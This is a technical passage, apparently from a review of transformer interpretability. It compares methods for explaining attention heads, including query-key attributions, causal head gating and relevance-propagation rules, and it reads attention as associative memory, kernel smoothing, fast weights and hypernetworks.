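In other cases, the main thing to explain is why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with another "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally". The graph had an edge from features on the earlier "Sally" straight to the output, so it showed only that the model had attended to that word and copied it, not why it had attended there.

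The graph leaves out an induction head's comparison of the current word with the word before "Sally", because that comparison happens in the query-key circuit, whose output is held fixed. Earlier methods could find this step, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new graphs are a step backwards in this respect. They found many prompts for which the missing circuits made the graphs "essentially useless".

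The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features on option B but didn't show how the model picked it over the other two options.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues traced both answers back to features on the word "banana", but those features didn't differ in any way that explained the opposite answers. The answers differed because the attention weights routed the information through different heads, called concordance heads when the colour was right and discordance heads when it was wrong.

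### Explaining the scores

To explain such choices, Kamath and colleagues break each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Suppose the query token's vector is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ, and the key token's vector is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and directions wⱼ. The score is then

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W_QK wⱼ)

plus terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term is a *query-key attribution*. A positive one raises the score, and a negative one lowers it.

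On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended more strongly to a token if it was a name, and more strongly still if it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested the second effect by suppressing the feature "name of aunt or uncle" on the token "Sally", only in the query-key circuits of selected heads. This left the content those heads could copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. Like the edits to keys in Traylor and colleagues' small transformer, this intervention closes a gate without altering the signal it controls.

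The attributions also showed how "Sally" had acquired this feature. Some heads matched a first name in the query with a preceding title in the key, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." They copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token, where the induction heads could later use it.

An attention score can also have several independent causes. When a text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended at "Aunt Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for "the word after Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles also matched each other. The cross-terms between these two pairs were weak, so a single matching feature could not have accounted for the score.

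In the multiple-choice example, the keys of the right option contained a "correct answer" feature. The heads tended to attend to this feature in any context, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature on option B and, in further tests, added it to A or C. The model's answer changed accordingly. They could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs to that feature.

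For the banana question, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". No one could have predicted this result from the fixed-weight graph, because it has no path from the colour to the choice of head.

### Competition and compensation

The output depends on attention weights, but query-key attributions explain only attention scores. In the earlier sigmoid identity, a token's weight also depends on a threshold set by the other tokens, which an attribution of the token's own score doesn't explain.

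When the first token's score in the three-token head rises from 2 to 3, the second token's score stays at 1, so the attributions for that score stay the same, but the second token's weight falls from 0.245 to 0.114.

Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every competing token, but they have no automatic way to find the competitors that matter, so for now someone has to look through them.

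Other heads can also compensate when one head is changed. Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to do so. They needed to alter fewer than half as many heads when they fixed the attention weights of all the others, which supports this explanation. An analysis with every weight fixed will therefore tend to overstate the effect of disabling a single head, because it leaves out how the other heads respond.

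### Newer work on why heads attend

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for the parts of queries and keys that carry a chosen feature, without training a separate set of features first. They collect query-key pairs in which the feature matches and pairs in which it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other:

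ΔC = E[qkᵀ | match] − E[qkᵀ | no match]

The main directions of this matrix show where the feature lies in the queries and in the keys.

Researchers applied this method to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of the five categories they tested, such as fruits or animals, took up a single direction. Swapping two items' keys along these five directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use features that the method missed. Another drawback is that researchers have to decide in advance which feature to look for.

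*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines heads over a broad range of text instead of single prompts. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku extends induction to rhyme. On reaching "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". The head differs from an ordinary induction head only in its gating, where queries and keys match on the shared vowel sound. Its output-value circuit copies the line break in the usual way.

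A second head attends to the odd one out in a list. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The model's vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices are applied and the averages subtracted, the similarity is −0.47, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

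In a text about Zambia, the same head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written features for Zambia onto that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. The weight therefore made sense as a gate on what the token's vector contained, but it would have been misleading as a measure of the word's own relevance.

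HeadVis still analyzes one query and one key at a time. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise, by giving A a higher score. Their attributions wouldn't reveal such a rule, because it depends on competition between keys.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) accounts for this competition. Its method, ACC++, begins with a head that attends strongly to some token and identifies which earlier components caused it to do so. It splits each component's output into the directions that the head's query-key matrix responds to, then removes these pieces one at a time, starting with those that seem most important. After each removal it recalculates the softmax, stopping when the weight on the token drops below a threshold. A piece that raises every score equally is not counted as a cause,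 since it leaves the weights unchanged.

Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Compared with an earlier version of the method, which used a linear approximation of the softmax, ACC++ reduced the average number of connections from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. The change in how the softmax is handled can't explain the whole reduction, because they also made the pieces smaller and more precise. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to produce a piece, so its explanations stop at those layers.

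A different remedy is to keep the weights fixed but still give credit to whatever produced them. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) divide the credit for each attended token equally among its value, its key and the query. They tried this on the same kind of sentence in GPT-2 Small. Earlier interventions had shown that certain heads stop the model from repeating "John" by changing the queries of the heads that copy names. The method gave these heads a median rank of 1 among the influences on the queries and 10 among the influences on the keys.

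But high credit didn't always mean that a component mattered. Components in the first layer got a lot of credit even on control prompts from which Chen and colleagues had removed the task. The equal three-way split is also a convention, though they report that their results hold up under other choices.

Researchers can also change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes attention weights sparse. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution along a graph's edges.

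### Adding gates to find out which heads matter

The methods described so far treat the model's existing attention weights as gates. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) adds new gates as a measurement tool. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, at the same point where Qiu and colleagues placed their most successful gate. Training adjusts only these numbers to improve next-word prediction on a chosen task, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. Unlike a gate that responds to the text, each number is the same for every input.

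If a head has no effect on the task, its setting could end up anywhere. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the settings twice from a common starting point, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. Comparing the two results gives each head a role:

| Role | Setting when pushed towards 1 | Setting when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
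| Facilitating | high | high | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | little change |

Removing heads one after another in four Llama 3 models changed performance in the predicted directions. Almost two-thirds of the heads were irrelevant in tasks about syntax and common sense. In mathematics, 39.0% were irrelevant and 52.6% were facilitating.

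Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting ten times for each model and task, and the roles were much less stable than these averages suggest. On the syntax task, between 68% and 73% of heads were facilitating in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. Roles were more consistent in mathematics, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating every time. The syntax results suggest that several different sets of heads can perform the same function, so whether one head matters depends on which others are switched on. This fits the compensation that Kamath and colleagues observed.

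Nam and colleagues also trained one set of settings to keep a model's ability to infer a task from examples while destroying its ability to follow a written instruction, and another set to do the reverse. They tested both sets on turning singular nouns into plurals, a task left out of the fitting. The first set lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. The second lowered it to 0% with examples, but also to 21% with an instruction, even though it was meant to preserve the ability to follow one. The two abilities therefore rely on partly different heads, though the separation was incomplete for this task.

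Causal Head Gating identifies which heads matter for a task, but not what they do. Scaling down a head's whole output weakens the effect of both its attention pattern and the content it copies, so the result can't show which of the two the task needed.

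## Dividing credit between the attention weight and the content

When an attention weight multiplies a token's value, the product depends on both, so it isn't obvious how to divide credit between them. Attribution graphs treat the weights as constants and therefore assign all the credit to the content. Relevance propagation, an older method of explaining predictions, has two competing rules for this step, and both have precedents in work on LSTMs.

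### How relevance propagation works

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with one number at the output, such as the logit for "positive", and divides it among the inputs by working backwards through the network. Suppose unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ and has received credit Cⱼ from the layer above. It passes this credit on in proportion to what each input contributed:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Cⱼ

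If a unit has a value of 2 and a credit of 2, and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, the inputs receive credits of 3 and −1. The credits in each layer therefore add up to the same total, apart from any share that goes to bias terms. This conservation rule makes each credit a portion of the output.

The calculation needs only one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for every token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two methods agree exactly in a purely linear network. But the formula above covers only sums with fixed coefficients. In an attention head the coefficients also depend on the input, so the method needs another rule.

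### All the credit to the content

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) began with a simpler method, Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The paper showed that this method violates conservation in attention heads, where the credit leaving a head differs from the credit entering it by a term that depends on twice the covariance between the attention scores and the content. In the three-token head from the first section, this covariance is −0.140, so the credits add up to 0.120, although the output is 0.399. Layer normalization, which rescales a transformer's vectors, causes a much larger loss, removing nearly all the credit.

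Their remedy is to treat the attention weights, which they call "gating terms", as constants. The head then computes an ordinary weighted sum, and the linear rule applies:

Cⱼ = Σᵢ (aᵢⱼxⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ) Cᵢ

Ali and colleagues treat aᵢⱼ, the weight on token j in output i, as a constant. All the credit therefore goes to the content, and none to the queries or to the keys' effect on the weights. They also treat the scaling factor in layer normalization as a constant.

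In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) trace the rule to a "signal-take-all" rule that Arras and others proposed for recurrent networks in 2017 and applied to LSTMs again in 2019. When a gate multiplies a signal, the signal gets all the credit. For transformers, the 2025 paper treats the attention weight as the gate and a coordinate of the value vector as the signal. The repaired version of the 2019 proof assigns the two roles in the same way.

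Ali and colleagues checked conservation on two transformers, one trained on film reviews and one on images of digits. With both changes, the credits added up to roughly the output score, and the small discrepancies probably came from biases. With Gradient × Input on the digits, the sum of the credits tended to fall as the output rose.

They also tested whether the credits identified useful words. They replaced every word in a text with a placeholder, then restored the words in order of credit, highest first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct label's probability, so higher scores are better. The last two columns are for tweets.

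| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Hate speech | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in the last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.663 | 0.542 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.652 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.675 |
| Constant normalization factors | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.735 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.750 |

Most of the improvement came from holding the normalization factors constant. On IMDB, holding only the attention weights constant did slightly worse than Gradient × Input. Adding this to constant normalization factors gained 0.001 to 0.015 on the nine datasets. It helped more in a test that removed the least important words first and measured the change in the output, where the error on SST-2 fell from 1.78 to 1.56. The results support the combined method, but they are weak evidence that gates in particular should receive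 no credit.

### Half the credit to the weight

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that treating the attention weights as constant leaves the queries and keys unexplained. They split the credit for each product aᵢⱼvⱼ equally between the attention weight and the value. They argue from symmetry that neither factor contributes more, since the product would be zero if either factor were zero. According to Arras and colleagues, a similar rule had already appeared for modified LSTMs.

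The weight's half then has to pass back through the softmax. If the weights αᵢ have credits Aᵢ, the credit for score eᵢ is

eᵢ(Aᵢ − αᵢ Σₖ Aₖ)

The method finally divides each score's credit equally between the query and the key that produced it.

The softmax step doesn't conserve credit. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by noting that a softmax over n scores returns 1/n for each even when every score is zero, as if it had a built-in bias, and they assign the missing credit to this bias.

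Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve credit. This can make credits extremely large, because such a rule may give credit to a score of zero, and the next step back divides by that score. In an example with the language model LLaMa 2, two conserving rules produced credits as large as 10¹⁵, while credits from AttnLRP and from treating the attention weights as constants stayed between −4 and 4.

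### The three-token head again

The three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, values of 0, 2 and −1, and attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the weights are treated as constants, each token's credit is its weight times its value, which gives 0, 0.489 and −0.090.

Under the equal split, the values get half of these amounts, 0, 0.245 and −0.045, and so do the attention weights. The weights' credits add up to 0.200. The softmax rule turns them into the following credits for the scores:

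- Token 1: 2 × (0 − 0.665 × 0.200) = −0.266
- Token 2: 1 × (0.245 − 0.245 × 0.200) = 0.196
- Token 3: 0 × (−0.045 − 0.090 × 0.200) = 0

For each token, the table adds the credit for its score to the credit for its value, without taking the final step of splitting the score's credit between query and key. The masking column gives the original output minus the output after we remove the token and the softmax redistributes its weight.

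| Token | Masking | Constant weights | Equal split | Equal split, all scores lowered by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.794 | 0 | −0.266 | 0.399 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.489 | 0.441 | −0.539 |
| 3 | −0.138 | −0.090 | −0.045 | 0.270 |
| Sum | −0.414 | 0.399 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The constant-weight rule gives the first token, the attention sink, no credit. Yet removing the sink triples the output, from 0.399 to 1.193, because its weight goes to the other two tokens. For the tokens that carry content, the rule gives results close to those from masking.

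The earlier formula for removing a token from a weighted average explains the difference. Masking measures a token's value relative to the output, whereas the constant-weight rule measures it relative to zero. The two would agree exactly if each token had its own sigmoid gate, because removing one token would leave the other gates unchanged. In this head, the error comes entirely from treating competing weights as independent gates.

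The equal split does better here, giving the sink negative credit and ranking the tokens in the same order as masking does, but this agreement depends on the arbitrary level of the scores. Lowering every score by 5 leaves the attention weights unchanged, yet it flips the sign of every credit under the equal split and reverses the ranking. This happens because the softmax rule multiplies by the score itself, which treats a score of zero as neutral. The softmax gives zero no special role, since any set of equal scores produces equal weights.

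In a complete transformer, tracing the credit back to the token vectors removes part of this problem. If the constant comes from a bias vector added to every key, the extra credit goes to that bias, and the token vectors get the same credit as before. If it comes from a component the token vectors share, the extra credit stays with the tokens, even though the constant had no effect on the weights.

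Another weakness of the softmax rule is that it gives the scores almost no credit when nearly all the attention is on one token. Take two tokens with scores of 7 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The first token gets a weight of 0.999, so the output is also 0.999. Its value receives a credit of 0.500 and its score only 0.003, while the remaining 0.496 goes to the bias. The rule uses the slope of the softmax, which is close to zero at this point, so a fully open gate passes almost no credit to whatever opened it. Achtibat and colleagues recognise that a saturated softmax blocks credit, but point out that within attention the value still receives its half.

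### Tests on language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared the rules by removing tokens in order of credit. If the credits are accurate, removing the most credited tokens first should lower the model's output faster than removing the least credited first. For LLaMa 2, they used the area between the two output curves as the score. They asked two other models questions about a passage and recorded how often the token with the most credit lay within the answer.

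They also applied the equal split to one kind of layer at a time. LLaMa 2 and Mixtral have feed-forward layers in which a nonlinear function of the input multiplies a linear one, as in a gated linear unit. Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model whose router uses softmax weights. The baseline holds all of these multipliers constant.

| Where credit is split equally | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answers | Flan-T5, answers |
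|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Attention and gated feed-forward layers | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| All of these and the router | – | – | 0.96 | – |

Changing the attention rule produced roughly half of the total gain on LLaMa 2. The rest came from the gated feed-forward layers, which are much less disputed examples of gating. So if these scores are a good measure, they count against giving gates no credit in general, but they don't suggest that attention weights aren't really gates and therefore need special treatment.

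In vision transformers, it hardly mattered whether credit was split equally between the attention weight and the content or the weights were treated as constants. When both methods used the same improved rule for linear layers, the equal split scored 6.19 and constant weights scored 6.06 on one model. Achtibat and colleagues recommend not passing credit through the softmax in such models when speed is important.

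The constant-weight rule gives the sink in the three-token head no credit, because the sink's value is zero. Yet in Achtibat and colleagues' LLaMa 2 example, the same rule put strong credit on the start-of-text token, while the equal split put the most credit on the correct answer. Arras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 with ALTI-Logit, another method that holds the weights constant. The start token probably gets this credit because its value is small but not zero, and many heads in many layers attend to it. Some of those heads may also carry real content from it to other tokens.

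### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues found a more basic problem with splitting credit equally. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 however we bracket it, but the credits depend on the brackets:

| Calculation | Credit for 2 | Credit for 3 | Credit for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting each factor to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

To check whether this matters in a trained network, they built two attention models without a softmax to classify images of digits. One multiplied the queries by the keys first, and the other multiplied the keys by the values first. The models shared their parameters and computed the same function, but their pixel credits had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. The correlation between pixel credits and leave-one-out was 0.07 for one model and −0.07 for the other.

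In ordinary attention, the softmax lies between the two multiplications, so they can't be regrouped. The example therefore weakens the argument for the equal split more than it weakens the split's results in standard transformers. The two factors are symmetric only when the calculation is written in a particular way.

You et al. then compared the rules on a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They measured how closely each method's credits correlated with the effect of masking single tokens. They also ran removal tests like those of Achtibat et al. and recorded the gap between the results for the two orders of removal.

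| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Equal split | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, constant weights agreed much better with leave-one-out, while the equal split did slightly better in the removal test. On IMDB, the correlations were almost the same, and constant weights had the larger removal gap. You et al. describe the SST pattern as general, but their IMDB results don't fit it.

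The two tests measure different things. On IMDB, leave-one-out's removal gap was less than half that of either rule. Long reviews are repetitive, so masking one word can have little effect even when the classifier relies on that kind of word. The removal test measures the joint effect of taking out many tokens, in blocks of 16 on IMDB, so disagreement with leave-one-out doesn't by itself make an explanation wrong.

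You et al. also switched individual layers from the equal split to constant weights. On SST, switching only the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all of them. Switching only the first six raised it to 0.29. The best single layer to switch was the tenth, which gave 0.32. On IMDB the effects were smaller. Switching the first seven layers raised the correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, but switching the last two lowered it to 0.20. Constant weights in the middle and late layers therefore clearly help on SST's short sentences, but on IMDB's long reviews they help only in the middle layers.

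They suspect that the softmax rule causes the error, because it predicts the effect of a small change in the scores, and removing a token can be a large change. However, the constant-weight rule avoids both the softmax step and the equal split before it, so the comparison can't separate these two sources of error. The study also covers only one transformer architecture.

### A test with a known answer

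Arras and colleagues used a task in which grammar identifies the word that should matter. They took about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences and had each model choose between a singular and a plural verb. Every sentence had at least one noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, so the nearest noun was misleading. They then credited each word with a share of the difference between the two verb forms' logits. The table shows how often one of the two tokens with the most credit was part of the verb's subject.

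| Model | Constant weights | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| BERT, large | 56.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-2 Small | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 69.0% | 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 74.7% | 88.5% |

The equal split was better on BERT and Llama, and constant weights were better on GPT-2. ALTI-Logit beat both on GPT-2, at 86.7% and 88.5%. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. Llama's large difference may come partly from its gated feed-forward layers, which the two methods also treat differently. BERT and GPT-2 don't have such gates, so their differences must come from attention.

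The task counts an explanation as good if it puts its credit on the subject. But the model may have used other words to identify which noun was the subject, and those words would affect the attention weights. A method that correctly credited them would score lower. This makes the equal split's success on BERT and Llama more impressive, but it also means the test measures whether a method finds the content, not whether it explains the gate.

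### Inputs that act only through the weights

The choice of rule matters most when an input influences the output only by setting the attention weights. Ali and colleagues note that if the weights are treated as constant, the sequence supplying the queries "appears disconnected" and gets no credit. In the basic two-text model, the hypothesis affects the answer only through the weights. The constant-weight rule would therefore give all the credit to the premise, even though accuracy falls to chance without the hypothesis.

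Suppose we keep the premise but replace the hypothesis, and the model's answer changes from "entailment" to "contradiction". The rule would divide the credit for each answer among the same premise words and give none to the hypothesis, the only input that changed. The credits would still add up to the output in each case, so a method can satisfy conservation and still credit the wrong inputs.

If the second text also reaches the classifier by another route, it gets credit for what it contributes through that route. For example, when BERT reads both texts as one sequence, the hypothesis tokens have their own value vectors. The constant-weight rule can then credit these tokens for their content, but still not for directing attention to particular words in the premise.

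The equal split gives the query some credit, but the amount can be misleading. In the three-token head, the scores have a total credit of −0.070, and half of it, −0.035, goes to the query, which suggests that the query slightly lowered the output. In fact, the query raised it by 0.066. If we replace the query with zeros, and the scores are plain dot products, all three tokens get equal weight and the output falls from 0.399 to 0.333. The rule gets the sign wrong because it measures only the effect of a small change around the current scores, and making the query slightly stronger would lower the output.

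A token's position can also act mainly through the attention weights. *Revisiting LRP* criticises existing relevance methods for transformers because they ignore the position encoding, which breaks conservation and loses credit that belongs to the structure of the text. Many current models add position information only to the queries and keys. In such a model, a head that always attends to the previous token gets its pattern from position, but the constant-weight rule credits only the content of that token.

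## Other readings: memory lookup, weighted averaging and generated weights

Besides gating, researchers have described attention mathematically as a memory that retrieves stored items, a statistical average over similar cases, and a network whose weights depend on its input. Each of these descriptions is exact only under certain conditions, and each explains something that calling the attention weights gates does not.

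### Retrieval from an associative memory

A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from a partial or noisy version. It starts from that version and updates its state repeatedly. Each update lowers a quantity called the energy, whose low points ideally lie at or near the stored patterns.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended a recent form of this network from binary patterns to vectors of real numbers. If the columns of X are the stored patterns xⱼ and ξ is the state, the energy is, up to a constant,

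E = −(1/β) ln Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

The first term is low when the state matches a stored pattern well, and the second stops the state from growing without limit. The update is

ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

If the state is a query, the patterns are keys and β is 1/√dₖ, the softmax produces a transformer's attention weights. But the update returns a weighted sum of keys, while an attention head returns a weighted sum of values. Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the result by another matrix to get a sum of values, which makes each value a linear function of its key. In the original transformer, a token's vector has 512 coordinates and each key only 64, so a value can contain information that its key lacks. The equivalence therefore holds for an ordinary head's attention weights, but not always for its output. A head also performs only one update, whereas a Hopfield network can perform many.

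The memory reading explains when one lookup is enough. The separation of a key is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other key. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that the retrieval error shrinks exponentially as β times the separation grows. Suppose a memory holds the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Each key then has a separation of 0.4. A query equal to the first key returns 3.80 when β is 1 and 4.95 when β is 10. In gating terms, the larger β has nearly closed the second token's gate, and the memory theory uses the geometry of the keys to predict how far it closes.

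They also prove that the number of random patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With their example settings for 75 coordinates, the guaranteed minimum is only about 11 patterns, though the true capacity may be much higher.

Some attention heads average over much of the text instead of looking up a few tokens. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens it took to account for 90% of each head's attention in a pretrained BERT. Many heads in the first layer typically needed more than half of the tokens. Heads that needed at most 1/32 of the tokens were common in layers 6 to 8. During training, heads began by averaging, and most later became more selective.

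### An average weighted by similarity

Kernel smoothing is a statistical method from the 1960s. It estimates a quantity at one point by averaging the known values at other points, with more weight on those nearby. The kernel is the function that measures nearness. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, write attention in the same form:

out(q) = Σⱼ k(q, xⱼ) v(xⱼ) / Σⱼ k(q, xⱼ)

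Setting the kernel k to the exponential of the attention score gives ordinary softmax attention. The match is exact for self-attention and cross-attention, with or without a mask, and for any values. However, k is a kernel only in a loose sense. Strictly, a kernel must be symmetric, but a transformer uses different matrices for queries and keys, so token A's score for token B can differ from B's score for A.

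Tsai and colleagues tested whether this asymmetry matters by making the two matrices equal. They also tried other kernels. The table gives BLEU for German-to-English translation, where higher is better, and perplexity for language modelling, where lower is better.

| Kernel | BLEU, separate matrices | BLEU, shared matrix | Perplexity, separate matrices | Perplexity, shared matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
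| Linear | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train |
| Squared | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Sharing the matrix made little difference, so a symmetric measure of similarity was enough for these models. Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of the linear kernel to negative scores, which a kernel smoother doesn't allow. The more likely cause is dividing by the sum of the scores, which can be close to zero when some scores are positive and others negative. Other researchers have trained linear attention successfully without this division, so negative scores can't be the whole explanation.

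Unlike the gating reading, the kernel reading also gives a reason to treat word content and position separately. The original transformer adds a position vector to each word vector before computing the scores. Tsai and colleagues instead multiplied a kernel for content by a kernel for position. This lowered perplexity from 30.97 to 24.28 and raised BLEU from 33.98 to 34.71.

Smoothing and gating meet in a result from *DiScoFormer* (2025), which relates softmax attention to the Gaussian kernel. The algebra behind it, leaving out the scaling of the scores, is

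exp(q·k) = exp(½‖q‖²) × exp(−½‖q − k‖²) × exp(½‖k‖²)

The first factor is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it. The second is a Gaussian kernel, which depends on the distance between query and key. The third depends only on the key and gives more weight to tokens with longer keys. If all the keys have the same length, the head is an exact Gaussian smoother. Otherwise, the third factor also scales each token's weight by an amount that doesn't depend on the query, much like the gates in the 2019 proof.

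### Weights written while reading

A network's weights normally stay fixed after training. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that attention without the softmax can be read as a network that keeps rewriting some of its own weights. Without the softmax, a head's output is

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Wq

The bracket is a matrix, W, and each new token adds one term to it. The trained matrices that produce the keys and values are called "slow" weights, and the entries of W are "fast" weights. Apart from normalization, the computation is the same as in a system that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, where one network learns to change the weights of another.

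The softmax prevents this rearrangement, because no finite matrix built from the keys alone can reproduce exp(k·q) for every query. Linear transformers avoid the problem by replacing the exponential with φ(k)·φ(q), where φ returns a vector of fixed length. The fast-weight reading is exact for these models, with the normalization computed from a second running sum.

The memory reading explains a limit that a list of gate values would not show. The matrix W has a fixed size however long the text is, and stored items interfere unless their keys are at right angles to each other. In d dimensions, at most d keys can meet that condition. The two keys in the small memory above do not, so with W = (6.2, 1.6), the query (1, 0) returns 6.2 instead of 5.

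To let the model correct stored items, Schlag and colleagues changed how it writes. Their model first looks up the value v̄ already stored under the new key, then writes only the difference:

W_new = W + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

Here β is a sigmoid of the current token's vector, so it is an ordinary gate on writing, unrelated to the β in the Hopfield network. With the gate fully open, storing 4 under the key (1, 0) makes that key return 4, whereas adding the new item to the memory would make it return 10.2. The small transformer that Traylor and colleagues trained on a working-memory task could not erase an outdated symbol and relied on newer entries to outweigh it.

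### A linear map for each pair of tokens

A hypernetwork produces the weights of another network, which sometimes amounts to gating. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) mentions hypernetworks that only scale the rows of a fixed matrix W by a generated vector g. Applying the scaled matrix to x gives g ⊙ (Wx), so g gates each coordinate of the output.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, apply the idea to all the heads of a layer together. Let aₕᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives token j in head h, and let Mₕ be that head's combined value and output matrix. The layer's output for token i is

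outᵢ = Σⱼ (Σₕ aₕᵢⱼ Mₕ) xⱼ

The bracket is a matrix specific to the pair i and j. The layer builds it by mixing the heads' fixed matrices, and the attention weights across heads are a code that determines the mixture. The equation holds exactly for softmax attention, linear attention and cross-attention. It differs from the fast-weight equation, where the matrix is a sum over tokens rather than heads.

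Suppose one head copies a token's two coordinates and another swaps them. For the token (3, 1), the code (0.9, 0.1) weights the copy by 0.9 and the swap by 0.1, which gives (2.8, 1.2). The code (0.1, 0.9) gives (1.2, 2.8). Each number in the code still gates one head's contribution, but together they determine what operation the layer applies to the token. With a single head, the code can only scale one fixed matrix. The hypernetwork reading therefore explains how a layer could combine a few operations in new ways.

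Schug and colleagues tested this on two kinds of puzzle. The first used functions from fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Each function joined several "and" terms with "or". A transformer received examples of a function's inputs and outputs, then predicted the output for a new input. The test functions combined terms from the training functions in new ways.

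The second puzzle was a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a grid of figures. Each panel held four numbers, and each number followed one of eight rules across a row, such as "add 1" or "the third is the sum of the first two". The model saw eight panels and had to predict all four numbers in the ninth. A quarter of the rule combinations appeared only during testing. With enough data and large enough models, every type of attention solved about 80% of these problems.

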